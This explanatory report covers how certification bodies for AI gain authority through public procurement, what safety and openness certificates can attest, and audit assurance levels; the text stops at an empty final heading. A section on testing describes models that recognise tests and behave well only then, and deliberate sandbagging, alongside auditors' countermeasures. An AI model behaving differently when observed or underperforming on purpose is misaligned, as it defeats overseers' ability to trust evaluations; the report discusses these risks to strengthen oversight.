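# Independent certification bodies for AI models and how they gain authority over public purchasing

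## What is a certification body, and when does its certificate decide who can sell?

A certification body is an organisation, separate from the buyer and the seller, that checks whether a product, system or company meets a written standard and issues a certificate if it does. Certifiers have long assessed electrical appliances, hospitals and computer security, and some now certify companies that build or use artificial intelligence.

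A certificate does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, notes that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A certificate gains force when others act on it, and a government buying AI is among those best placed to give it that force. If an agency refuses to open bids that lack a certain certificate, the certifier has considerable influence over who can sell to that agency.

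### One certificate from end to end

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, illustrates the whole chain. The chain starts with the scheme owner, which writes the standard and the rules of assessment. In this case, the scheme owners are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Their standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO does not issue certificates itself, and its public page *Conformity assessment* directs companies to an outside certifier.

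Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, a private certifier, had certified it under the standard (Anthropic, 2025). The certificate covers the company's management system rather than any particular Claude model, which is easy to miss when a developer advertises its certification.

An accreditor also has to check the certification body. Schellman's accreditor is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists what certifiers in this field must meet: the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems, one of ANAB's own rules, and a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006. This standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds requirements meant to show that certifiers of AI management systems are competent, consistent and reliable.

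Finally, a buyer can make a certificate a condition of bidding. In April 2026 the Indian state of Odisha invited bids to build and run AI-based public services. The Government of Odisha's *RFP for Selection of a System Integrator* (2026) requires both the bidder, or one member of a bidding consortium, and the company supplying the cloud computing to hold a valid ISO 42001 certificate. If a bidder fails these preliminary conditions, the state does not open its technical or price proposals.

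The criterion for bidders requires a certificate that is valid on the day of the bid but does not require the certifier to be accredited, so a certificate from an unaccredited firm would seem to qualify. The integrator and the cloud provider must hold the certificate, but neither needs to have made the model. The Government of Odisha gives a cloud provider two marks for offering its own language model and one mark for offering an open-source model or someone else's. If the provider offers a model it did not make, the model's developer needs no certificate under these criteria.

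### Who does the checking, and what they produce

In their vocabulary, ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the supplier does the checking, either itself or through an outside assessor it controls, such as a consultant. A second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in using the product, and ISO/IEC give central government purchasing organisations as an example. Certification is by definition a third-party assessment, so the assessor must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in using the product.

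By that definition, a government laboratory can be second-party even if it is independent of the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models. In March 2026 it agreed to support the testing needs of USAi, a platform through which federal agencies adopt AI, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. The platform belongs to the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's central purchasing. GSA said the aim was clearer and more consistent ways to measure AI systems before agencies use them. When CAISI does this work for GSA, it acts on the buyer's behalf.

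Its work there is also an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation can end without a finding that the model meets a standard, or even with a warning. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) discusses a US executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency designate a model as a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Tillipman calls this designation a risk label and warns against reading it as a seal of approval.

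An audit compares an organisation's practices and claims with stated criteria. The ISO 42001 certificate is based on an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a much deeper kind for the developers of the most capable models, in which auditors would examine model internals and governance records and interview staff. They set out four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit can produce a long, heavily qualified report that a buyer may not know how to use.

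Certification is a formal statement, based on the findings, that the standard's requirements are met, as Schellman issued for Anthropic. The certifier can later suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is a similar statement by a higher body that a certifier is competent and impartial. In March 2026, the British certifier BSI announced that ANAB had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, after the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had done so (BSI, 2026).

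In self-declaration, the supplier itself states that it complies, without involving any of these people. ISO/IEC use "attestation" for any statement of conformity, whoever makes it, but in US purchasing the word often means the supplier's own statement. GSA's contract clause for large language models, in effect since October 19, 2026, relies largely on self-declaration. As the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor shows compliance by passing the terms down to its subcontractors, collecting their attestations and documenting its own due diligence.

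### The scale of procurement authority

Procurement authority is a certificate's power to affect who may sell to a buyer, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest degree, the certificate only gives buyers information. Anthropic, for example, posted its certificate on its website, where purchasing officers can give it as much weight as they like, including none. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten instruments of AI governance and gives ISO/IEC 42001 the lowest possible rating, "none", for its value as a market signal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues advocate a new kind of certification, so they have some reason to rate the existing kind poorly. Odisha had also made the same certificate a condition of bidding three months before the paper appeared, but the rating seems about right wherever no buyer has written the certificate into its terms.

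A certificate has more influence when it earns points in the comparison of bids. Bidders can calculate the size of this scoring advantage in advance. The Government of Odisha marks technical proposals out of 100. A bidder gets 2 marks for level 3 of CMMI, a rating of how well an organisation controls its software work, and 5 marks for level 5. The state then converts each technical score into a percentage of the best one and each price into a score (the lowest price divided by the bidder's own, times 100), and weights the two at 70 and 30 percent. If two bidders differ only in their CMMI level, one with level 5 and 90 marks and the other with level 3 and 87, their technical scores become 100 and 96.7. The second bidder finishes 2.3 points behind, so the first could charge about 8 percent more and still tie.

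The next step up is the pass/fail condition, which a bidder must meet to be eligible. Odisha treats ISO 42001 this way. For CMMI, it makes level 3 compulsory and gives extra marks for level 5. Tillipman calls the pass/fail form a floor and the scoring form a discriminator, and argues that the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because firms change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate. A discriminator can then become a floor through statute, executive policy or the terms of individual tenders.

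At the top of the scale, the buyer accepts only one certificate as proof. An ordinary pass/fail condition gives a certifier less authority. A bidder who needs ISO 42001, for example, can choose among Schellman, BSI and their competitors, so most of the authority belongs to the standard rather than to any single certifier. Dubai comes close to accepting only one certificate. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* reports that in October 2025 the emirate's finance department urged government entities to give AI service and consultancy contracts only to holders of the Dubai AI Seal, which a single public body issues. "Urged" is weaker than "ordered", but the same announcement calls the seal a requirement.

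According to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* page, the seal verifies that a firm provides AI technology, and its six tiers rank the firm's contribution to Dubai's economy. The assessors consider factors such as the number of AI specialists on staff, current projects and partnerships. The published criteria don't include any test of a model. A certificate can therefore have close to the maximum possible power over sales and still give the buyer almost no information about safety.

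### Why buyers and certifiers need each other

Governments hand over this power because most of their purchasing staff cannot check the models themselves. According to Tillipman, most US agency buyers don't have the specialist knowledge or testing facilities to judge a cutting-edge model. They also can't see secret intelligence about threats, and they lack the confidence to rely on their own verdict. They already rely on central assurance for cloud services through FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises those services for federal use, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the same security analysis. Agencies also don't want to be blamed for picking the model behind a major cyber incident, and a credential helps them defend their choice.

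Brundage and colleagues point out that much of the evidence about a model's safety is confidential, often for good reason, so even an expert working from public information can miss serious faults. Buyers could rely on a shared assessment by someone with inside access instead of each negotiating for that access.

Without a verdict that buyers trust, careful developers may struggle to get paid for their care. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to this problem. Suppose a carefully built system is worth 100 to an agency and a careless one 60, and the agency cannot tell them apart. If it thinks the two equally likely, it will pay at most 80. A careful developer with costs of 90 then has to leave the market or cut corners, and as careful sellers drop out, the agency has reason to offer even less. It is hard to say how closely AI purchasing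 fits this model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 27 percent felt they had in-house expertise on responsible AI and 14 percent rated their own ability to assess its risks as good. The sample is small and consists of investors, but it would be a little surprising if the average purchasing office did much better.

The certifier has the opposite problem, since it may have the expertise but no way to make anyone submit to assessment. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information mostly do so through one-off contracts, and that these developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A developer who dislikes a certifier's terms can walk away and lose very little. Once an important buyer requires the certificate, a developer who walks away loses the contract,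 and the threat to withdraw a certificate also begins to matter.

SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, is the usual example of a standard that became compulsory without legislation. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, large corporate buyers began to require independent proof of security from their vendors, and adoption spread along supply chains until the standard was mandatory in practice. Governments and other customers could do the same for AI, and insurers might do something similar by tying cover to audits. But a government differs from other customers because, as Tillipman describes it, it is the largest buyer, writes the rules and decides who can do business with it. Its terms can also reach a developer who never signs a government contract, because the main contractor passes them on to its suppliers.

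### Private and quasi-public certifiers

An agency that cannot judge an AI model would also struggle to judge the body that certifies it. One solution is accreditation, and another is for the state to choose the certifiers.

A private certifier needs no public appointment. Schellman, for example, relies on its reputation and on accreditation from a body that belongs to the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit. A quasi-public certifier is usually also a private organisation, but the state has designated, licensed or accredited it. US laws and bills on AI use the term "independent verification organisation" for such a body. The distinction is blurry, since a private certifier such as BSI can have accreditors that hold their positions by government appointment, as BSI's British and Dutch accreditors do. ISO/IEC accept that an accreditor's authority may come from government,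 contracts, scheme owners or market acceptance. Brundage and colleagues want a mixture for AI, with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval.

State recognition does not by itself give a certifier authority over procurement, because a government can license a certifier whose certificates no public buyer ever requires. Odisha, by contrast, made ISO 42001 certification a pass/fail condition without requiring a government-designated certifier.

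### Safety and openness

An AI certificate could cover a model's safety, its openness, or both. A safety certificate would state that a model, or the company behind it, meets a standard for controlling certain dangers. An openness certificate would state how much of the model the public can inspect and use. GSA's new clause already distinguishes degrees of openness that a certifier could check. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that a "Fully Open Model" has its architecture, parameters, code and datasets publicly available for inspection, while an "Open-Weight Model" makes only its parameters public. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its output.

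A developer can hold either certificate without the other, and the two will sometimes conflict. Anyone can copy published weights, and the developer cannot then monitor the copies, repair their safeguards or take them back. A safety standard that requires those controls would exclude open-weight models, while an openness standard that requires publication would exclude developers who withhold their weights for safety. Brundage and colleagues restrict their auditing framework to closed-weight models and say that only part of it is relevant to open ones. A government that made both certificates pass/fail conditions might get very few bidders. But openness makes some of a safety certifier's work easier, since anyone can examine a published model without asking the developer for access.

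## What can a safety certificate for an AI model attest?

A safety certificate can cover a developer's management process, one version of a model, or a deployed system that uses the model. Suppose a housing agency wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. A process certificate would show that the developer has an organised way of finding and managing risks. A model certificate would show how one version of the model behaved in specific tests. A system certificate would cover the chatbot as tenants use it, including its instructions, its filters, the databases it can search and the staff who deal with its mistakes. The agency mostly needs assurance about the system, but the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that large developers advertise today cover the process.

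### The management process

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same template as ISO's standards for quality and information security. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a company has to plan its AI work, carry out the plan, check the results and correct any problems, in a repeating cycle. The company must also assess the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals or society. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as policy, staff roles, data and supplier relations. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

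An auditor working from this standard might ask who approves a new model for release, what that person has to read first, and whether the records show that these steps were followed. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the approval was wise. Google, which holds a certificate, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". In principle, two developers could both earn the certificate even if one accepts a model that gives dangerous help once in a thousand attempts and the other accepts no more than once in a million, as long as each has a documented way of deciding.

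ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify the safety or security" of a deployed system, according to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a technical supplement for machines such as robotaxis. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a company certified to the standard does not automatically comply with the EU's AI Act. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, may require clients with this general type of certificate to add a statement if the certification mark appears beside a product.

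Developers' announcements can still give the wrong impression. The Center for European Policy Analysis lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders. Microsoft wrote that its certificate shows the models on its Azure AI Foundry service, including OpenAI's, "are validated by an independent third party", which a purchasing officer could easily take to mean someone had tested the models.

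The scope of the certificates also varies. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 covers its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. A buyer therefore has to check that the auditors looked at the service on offer.

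ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certifiers, makes the audit more dependable without changing what it examines. Auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge (ISO, 2025), and the standard sets requirements for their competence, conflicts of interest, the time an audit should take, and when to suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate (ISO/IEC, 2025). It also allows a separate product-certification scheme to reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating checks. Other standards apply if a developer wants to put a mark of conformity on the AI product itself.

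A well-run company probably makes fewer careless mistakes, so the process certificate has some value. But there has been little time to find out how much it helps. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes the evidence on adoption of the standard as thin, since accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. The evidence on the standard's effects is probably no stronger.

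### One version of a model

A certificate for a model would have to name an exact version, because a developer has many. Brundage and colleagues mention intermediate versions saved during training, research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship model is well controlled and still miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. This matters particularly to government buyers because developers sometimes supply an agency with its own version, which may have different safeguards.

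The certificate would also have to state whether the safeguards were on during the tests. Tests with the safeguards on measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how hard it is to get around those refusals. Testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who did get around them. Brundage and colleagues consider tests without safeguards necessary for establishing any upper limit on a system's risk.

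Neither result covers the developer's security. A thief who copies the weights of a certified model can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers, and for reasons like this they want auditors to examine the whole company.

### The deployed system

A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once other software lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

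The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which AI agents hand off a task eight times. If the agents keep all the system's permissions, 48.7 percent of tasks end in an action outside the task's scope. If each handoff narrows the permissions, the figure falls to 3.16 percent, and if software also enforces the limits, it falls to 0.32 percent. These figures are calculated from an assumed error rate (an 8 percent chance of error at each handoff gives the first figure, 1 − 0.92⁸), so they don't measure how often real agents go wrong. But the model is the same in all three cases, so a certificate for the model alone would not distinguish between them.

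Assessing a system requires looking at how an organisation built it and uses it. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes have a catalogue of questions for this purpose. An assessor uses it to go through one AI application step by step and collect evidence about its technical properties, an approach that *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* contrasts with ISO/IEC 42001. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a broader method and tried it on two real systems.

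The assessor interviews people in every role, from the executives who wanted the system to the people it affects, and collects the data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one grade for how the team worked and another for the results. The final report puts the whole system in one of four classes. One class means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge the system, which is more useful to a buyer than a pass based on too little evidence.

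The researchers first tried the method on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut the tool down, and interviewed four employees. They then revised the method, applied it to a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing, and interviewed seven people there. They also gave six experts in auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked what they thought.

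A test of the model's answers would not have revealed the problems the researchers found at the private firm and the housing agency. At the firm, management had pushed for the tagging tool largely to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. In one of the two projects, the team had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some knowledge had been lost along the way.

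The trial was small, though, and Kim and colleagues skipped an important part of the method, which was to collect the systems' data, performance results and documentation. The grades for outcomes therefore remain largely untested. They also assessed their own method and had no rival method to compare it with. Most of the experts thought it sound and easy to learn, but one found it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Interviews can evidently uncover bad management, but nobody knows yet whether systems with good grades go on to behave safely.

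Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to measure outcomes directly. For the housing chatbot, outcomes include whether more eligible tenants get help and whether anyone loses a home because of bad advice, while the share of correct answers is an output. Their proposed certificate would cover deployed systems, give comparable results, measure benefits as well as risks, come from an independently governed body, and be simple enough for buyers to act on. It would have tiers, like the LEED rating for green buildings, which does not require a perfect score on every criterion. The entry tier would rely on evidence that responsible developers already produce, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of benefit.

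This is closer to what the housing agency wants to know, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues have not yet settled how to measure benefit, and a new system has no outcomes to measure when the agency chooses a supplier. A buyer concerned with safety would also need to check that a higher tier means lower risk, because a system could move up the tiers by helping more people without becoming any safer.

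### How much an auditor can see

How much confidence a certificate deserves also depends on how much access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in large part by the auditor's access.

| Level | Length | Typical access | A finding it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards on or off; a little internal information | Standard tests gave no evidence of a certain dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
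| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up when auditors repeat them, and staff followed the release rules | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
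| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks had never thought of |

Auditors take less on trust at higher levels. At AAL-1, they accept most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is based partly on the verification of arms-control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

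Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they were unsure about both.

These levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the model, so a buyer could easily misread them. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. If a tender required only "an AAL-2 audit", a dangerous model could qualify as long as it had been thoroughly audited. The agency would also have to specify which findings it required.

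### How many tests would be enough?

If a certifier runs n trials of a model and sees no failures, it can attest with 95 percent confidence that the model's failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the trials are independent and representative of real use. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

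If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, the certifier needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the certifier needs about 470,000 trials to support the same claim.

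Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is good enough depends on the failure. If the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a day, that rate means one failure every two days. The agency could accept that if a failure meant giving the wrong opening hours for an office, but not if it meant telling a tenant to ignore an eviction notice.

Software can run 300,000 trials in three weeks at about ten a minute, but someone also has to judge the answers. At two minutes each, a human expert would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The certifier would probably have another AI model do most of the grading, but if that model misses half the failures, the true bound is twice as high as the certifier thinks.

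The trials also have to be independent. A certifier might write 300 questions and have software reword each one a thousand times. If the model handles all the rewordings of a question the same way, the certifier has effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is 1 percent.

### Why real use breaks the assumptions

Some users try to make a model fail, so tests with ordinary questions can understate its failure rate. Suppose that ordinary tenants never trigger a certain failure, but one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds one time in five. The real failure rate is then 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times the bound the certifier calculated from 300,000 ordinary questions without a failure. Attackers also share what works, so the rate can rise after testing ends. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test safeguards under strong attack and to leave room for unstructured attempts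 to break them. This helps a good deal, but the certifier still has to guess how many real attackers there will be and how skilled they will be.

New tools make new kinds of failure possible. If the chatbot could only answer questions during the tests, the worst it could do was give a bad answer. Once the agency lets it edit tenants' records, it can delete one, which was not possible in any of the 300,000 trials.

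A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is an even harder problem. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more trials produce a longer clean record without showing how it behaves the rest of the time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that frontier systems are increasingly able to recognise tests and change their behaviour, but they give no figures on how often this happens. They cite the evaluation organisation METR for the view that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough.

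Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors keep their test questions private, run the tests where the developer cannot watch, and make them resemble real use. Developers should agree not to train on the questions, and auditors can plant marker data that would later reveal whether a developer had done so. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also use access to the model's internals to investigate "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on a test. Most of these precautions stop the developer from preparing the model for the test. Only realistic tests and the work on internals address whether the model itself can tell it is being tested, and neither is reliable enough to settle that question.

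A certifier can make a useful statistical claim if it states the conditions. It could attest, for example, that a specific version of a chatbot, with specific tools and filters, gave harmful advice in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary questions about housing.

### When should a certificate lapse?

Such a claim holds only for the configuration the certifier tested. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, the count of clean trials returns to zero unless the certifier has good reason to think the old results still apply. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, raises the same problem because it changes the model's parameters, even if the product keeps its name.

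The system around a model can also change while the model itself stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". A developer might switch on a new tool, relax a filter, replace the software that screens for dangerous requests, or send some users' questions to a different model at busy times. Any of these changes can substantially alter the risk, and the buyer may never hear about the change.

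The simplest remedy is an expiry date, which a purchasing officer can check in seconds. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). But an annual audit can go out of date within a day if the developer changes the tool, and the three-year term of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be far too long for a certificate about a model's behaviour.

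Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change fastest most often. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the configuration and the model's behaviour. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

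Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification. If the threshold is too high, a certificate will still cover a system that has changed substantially since it was certified. If it is too low, a developer might delay an urgent safety fix because the fix would suspend its certificate. An agency allowed to use only certified systems would also need a grace period, or it could lose its chatbot overnight because of a minor update.

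Auditors also have to notice when a certified system changes. Brundage and colleagues want developers to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but a developer who expects to lose the certificate has a reason not to. At AAL-2, auditors would therefore compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the model that users reach. This comparison would detect a swapped model more readily than a relaxed filter, so the continuous monitoring has to cover the safeguards as well.

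### Is the science ready?

These difficulties support the serious objection that the science is too immature for certification. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, concede that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. They also warn against standardising immature methods too rigidly. A premature certificate could do harm, because buyers tend to stop asking questions once they see one, and developers might work towards the certifier's tests and neglect risks that the tests don't cover.

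Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that certifiers could build on evidence that developers already produce. Frontier developers test their models before release, hire people to attack the models, log their behaviour in use and record incidents. A certifier could check this evidence independently and put it into a standard form that allows comparison between companies. As methods improved, the certifier would raise the thresholds for each tier in scheduled revisions.

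A safety certificate can credibly attest to what a developer has done. An auditor with enough access can check whether the developer ran the tests it reported, whether the results can be reproduced, whether it left out unfavorable results, and whether the model on sale is the one it tested. AAL-2 audits would cover much of this. These checks don't require a mature science of AI safety, and they would give a buyer more than the developer's word.

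The reply is much weaker for claims about how a model will behave. If a model can recognise a test, putting the results in a standard form doesn't make them more informative, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves argue that such evaluations are becoming less reliable. The objection therefore seems to hold for a certificate that simply calls a model safe, but not for one that makes specific, dated claims that an auditor has checked. The narrower certificate would be harder to use as a pass/fail condition, because the buyer has to work out whether the claims fit the intended use. The housing agency could use it to exclude a developer that had misreported its tests, but would still need to test the chatbot on its own tenants' questions.

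## How could the openness of a model be certified?

Openness should be easier to certify than safety, because most of the evidence is public. If a developer claims to have released its training code, anyone can try to download it. It is harder to settle how much a developer must release, and on what terms, before a certifier should call the model open.

### What a developer can release

Roughly speaking, software is open when people can read its source code and are allowed to change and share it. An AI model has parts besides code, and a developer can release some and withhold the rest. *Unbundling AI Openness* argues that each part matters in its own way for innovation, security, accountability and control.

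Suppose the housing agency wants to base its chatbot on an open model. With the weights and the code for running them, it can put the model on its own servers, adapt it by fine-tuning, and keep using it if the developer goes out of business. With the training code as well, a well-funded team could see how the developer made the model and try to build a similar one. The training data would let someone check whether the model learned from out-of-date tenancy law, or whether an attacker had planted harmful examples. A description of the data is less useful for this because nobody can search it for a particular document. The documentation covers the model's tests and known limits, and the licence determines what the agency may legally do with all these materials.

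A restrictive licence can make a model much less open than its release suggests. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, but according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from reusing it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 65 percent of the models and 72 percent of the datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, have no licence at all, so users of those models can't be sure what they are allowed to do.

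White and colleagues distinguish completeness from openness. A release is "complete" to the extent that it includes all the model's parts, and "open" if the licences let people use, change and share them.

### One bar or three classes

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, chose a single bar for AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to release three things:

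- the parameters, under terms that OSI approves
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence
- "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must cover all the training data, including any the developer cannot share. It must include where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it. OSI applies the same requirements when a developer releases only the weights and calls them "open source weights".

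The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes instead. White and colleagues divide a model into 17 parts, two of them optional, and each class includes everything in the class below it:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and two short documents called a model card and a data card, which describe the model and its training data.
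- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and any supporting tools the developer wrote.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at stages of the training.

Every required part needs an open licence except the training datasets, which may have any licence or none. If one part of a Class III release has a restrictive licence, the model does not qualify for any class. BLOOM's licence, for example, restricts how the model can be used, so White and colleagues call it "source-available" rather than open.

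*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an April 2024 draft of OSI's definition used 11 of the framework's parts, but their requirements differ. OSI requires the data-processing code, which the framework requires only in Class I. OSI doesn't require the model card or evaluation results, which the framework requires even in Class III, its lowest class. A model could therefore meet OSI's definition, which looks like the tougher test, and still not qualify for Class III.

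### Applying the tests to Olmo 3 and Kimi K3

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists an earlier version, OLMo, among the models that passed when Open Source Initiative volunteers tested the definition. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts or had incompatible terms. Olmo 3 should meet the definition too, and it looks like a Class I model under the Model Openness Framework. A certifier would still have to check every file in the release, since one missing training log or one unsuitable licence on a research paper could disqualify it from that class.

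The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model whose capabilities appear to match those of the best frontier models. Open-weight releases normally leave out the training code and data. If K3's release does too, it fails OSI's definition whatever its licence allows.

K3 might still reach Class III, which requires only a data card, but that depends on its licence. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, under the permissive MIT licence with an added term requiring companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" in their product. Few buyers would mind this term, but White and colleagues exclude projects that add restrictions to an open licence, so K3 would probably get no class if its licence has a similar one. A purchasing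 officer who saw only "unclassified" would learn little about the reason.

### How OSI gained authority over software

Soon after its founding in 1998, OSI hoped to register "open source" as a trademark, but it gave up in 1999 because the US trademark office was almost certain to find the term too descriptive. That left OSI with no legal means of stopping companies from misusing the term, but it could still review software licences and publish a list of the ones it approved.

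The list saved a lot of work because OSI had to review a licence only once, however many programs used it, and a company lawyer or purchasing officer could then look it up by name. Developers who ignored the list could expect public criticism. The software company Elastic had no legal duty to follow the list, but in 2021, when it moved its search engine to licences that OSI had not approved, it stopped calling the product open source. In 2024 it added an approved licence and announced that the product was open source again.

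Governments also came to rely on OSI's judgement. The US government's Federal Source Code Policy of 2016 told agencies to release at least 20 percent of their new custom-built code as open source in a three-year pilot, and its definition of open-source software referred to OSI's. Italy's 2019 guidelines on how public bodies acquire and reuse software went further, counting a licence as open if OSI has approved it. Neither government had appointed OSI to this role, but OSI had a usable list before they needed one.

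### Does that authority extend to models?

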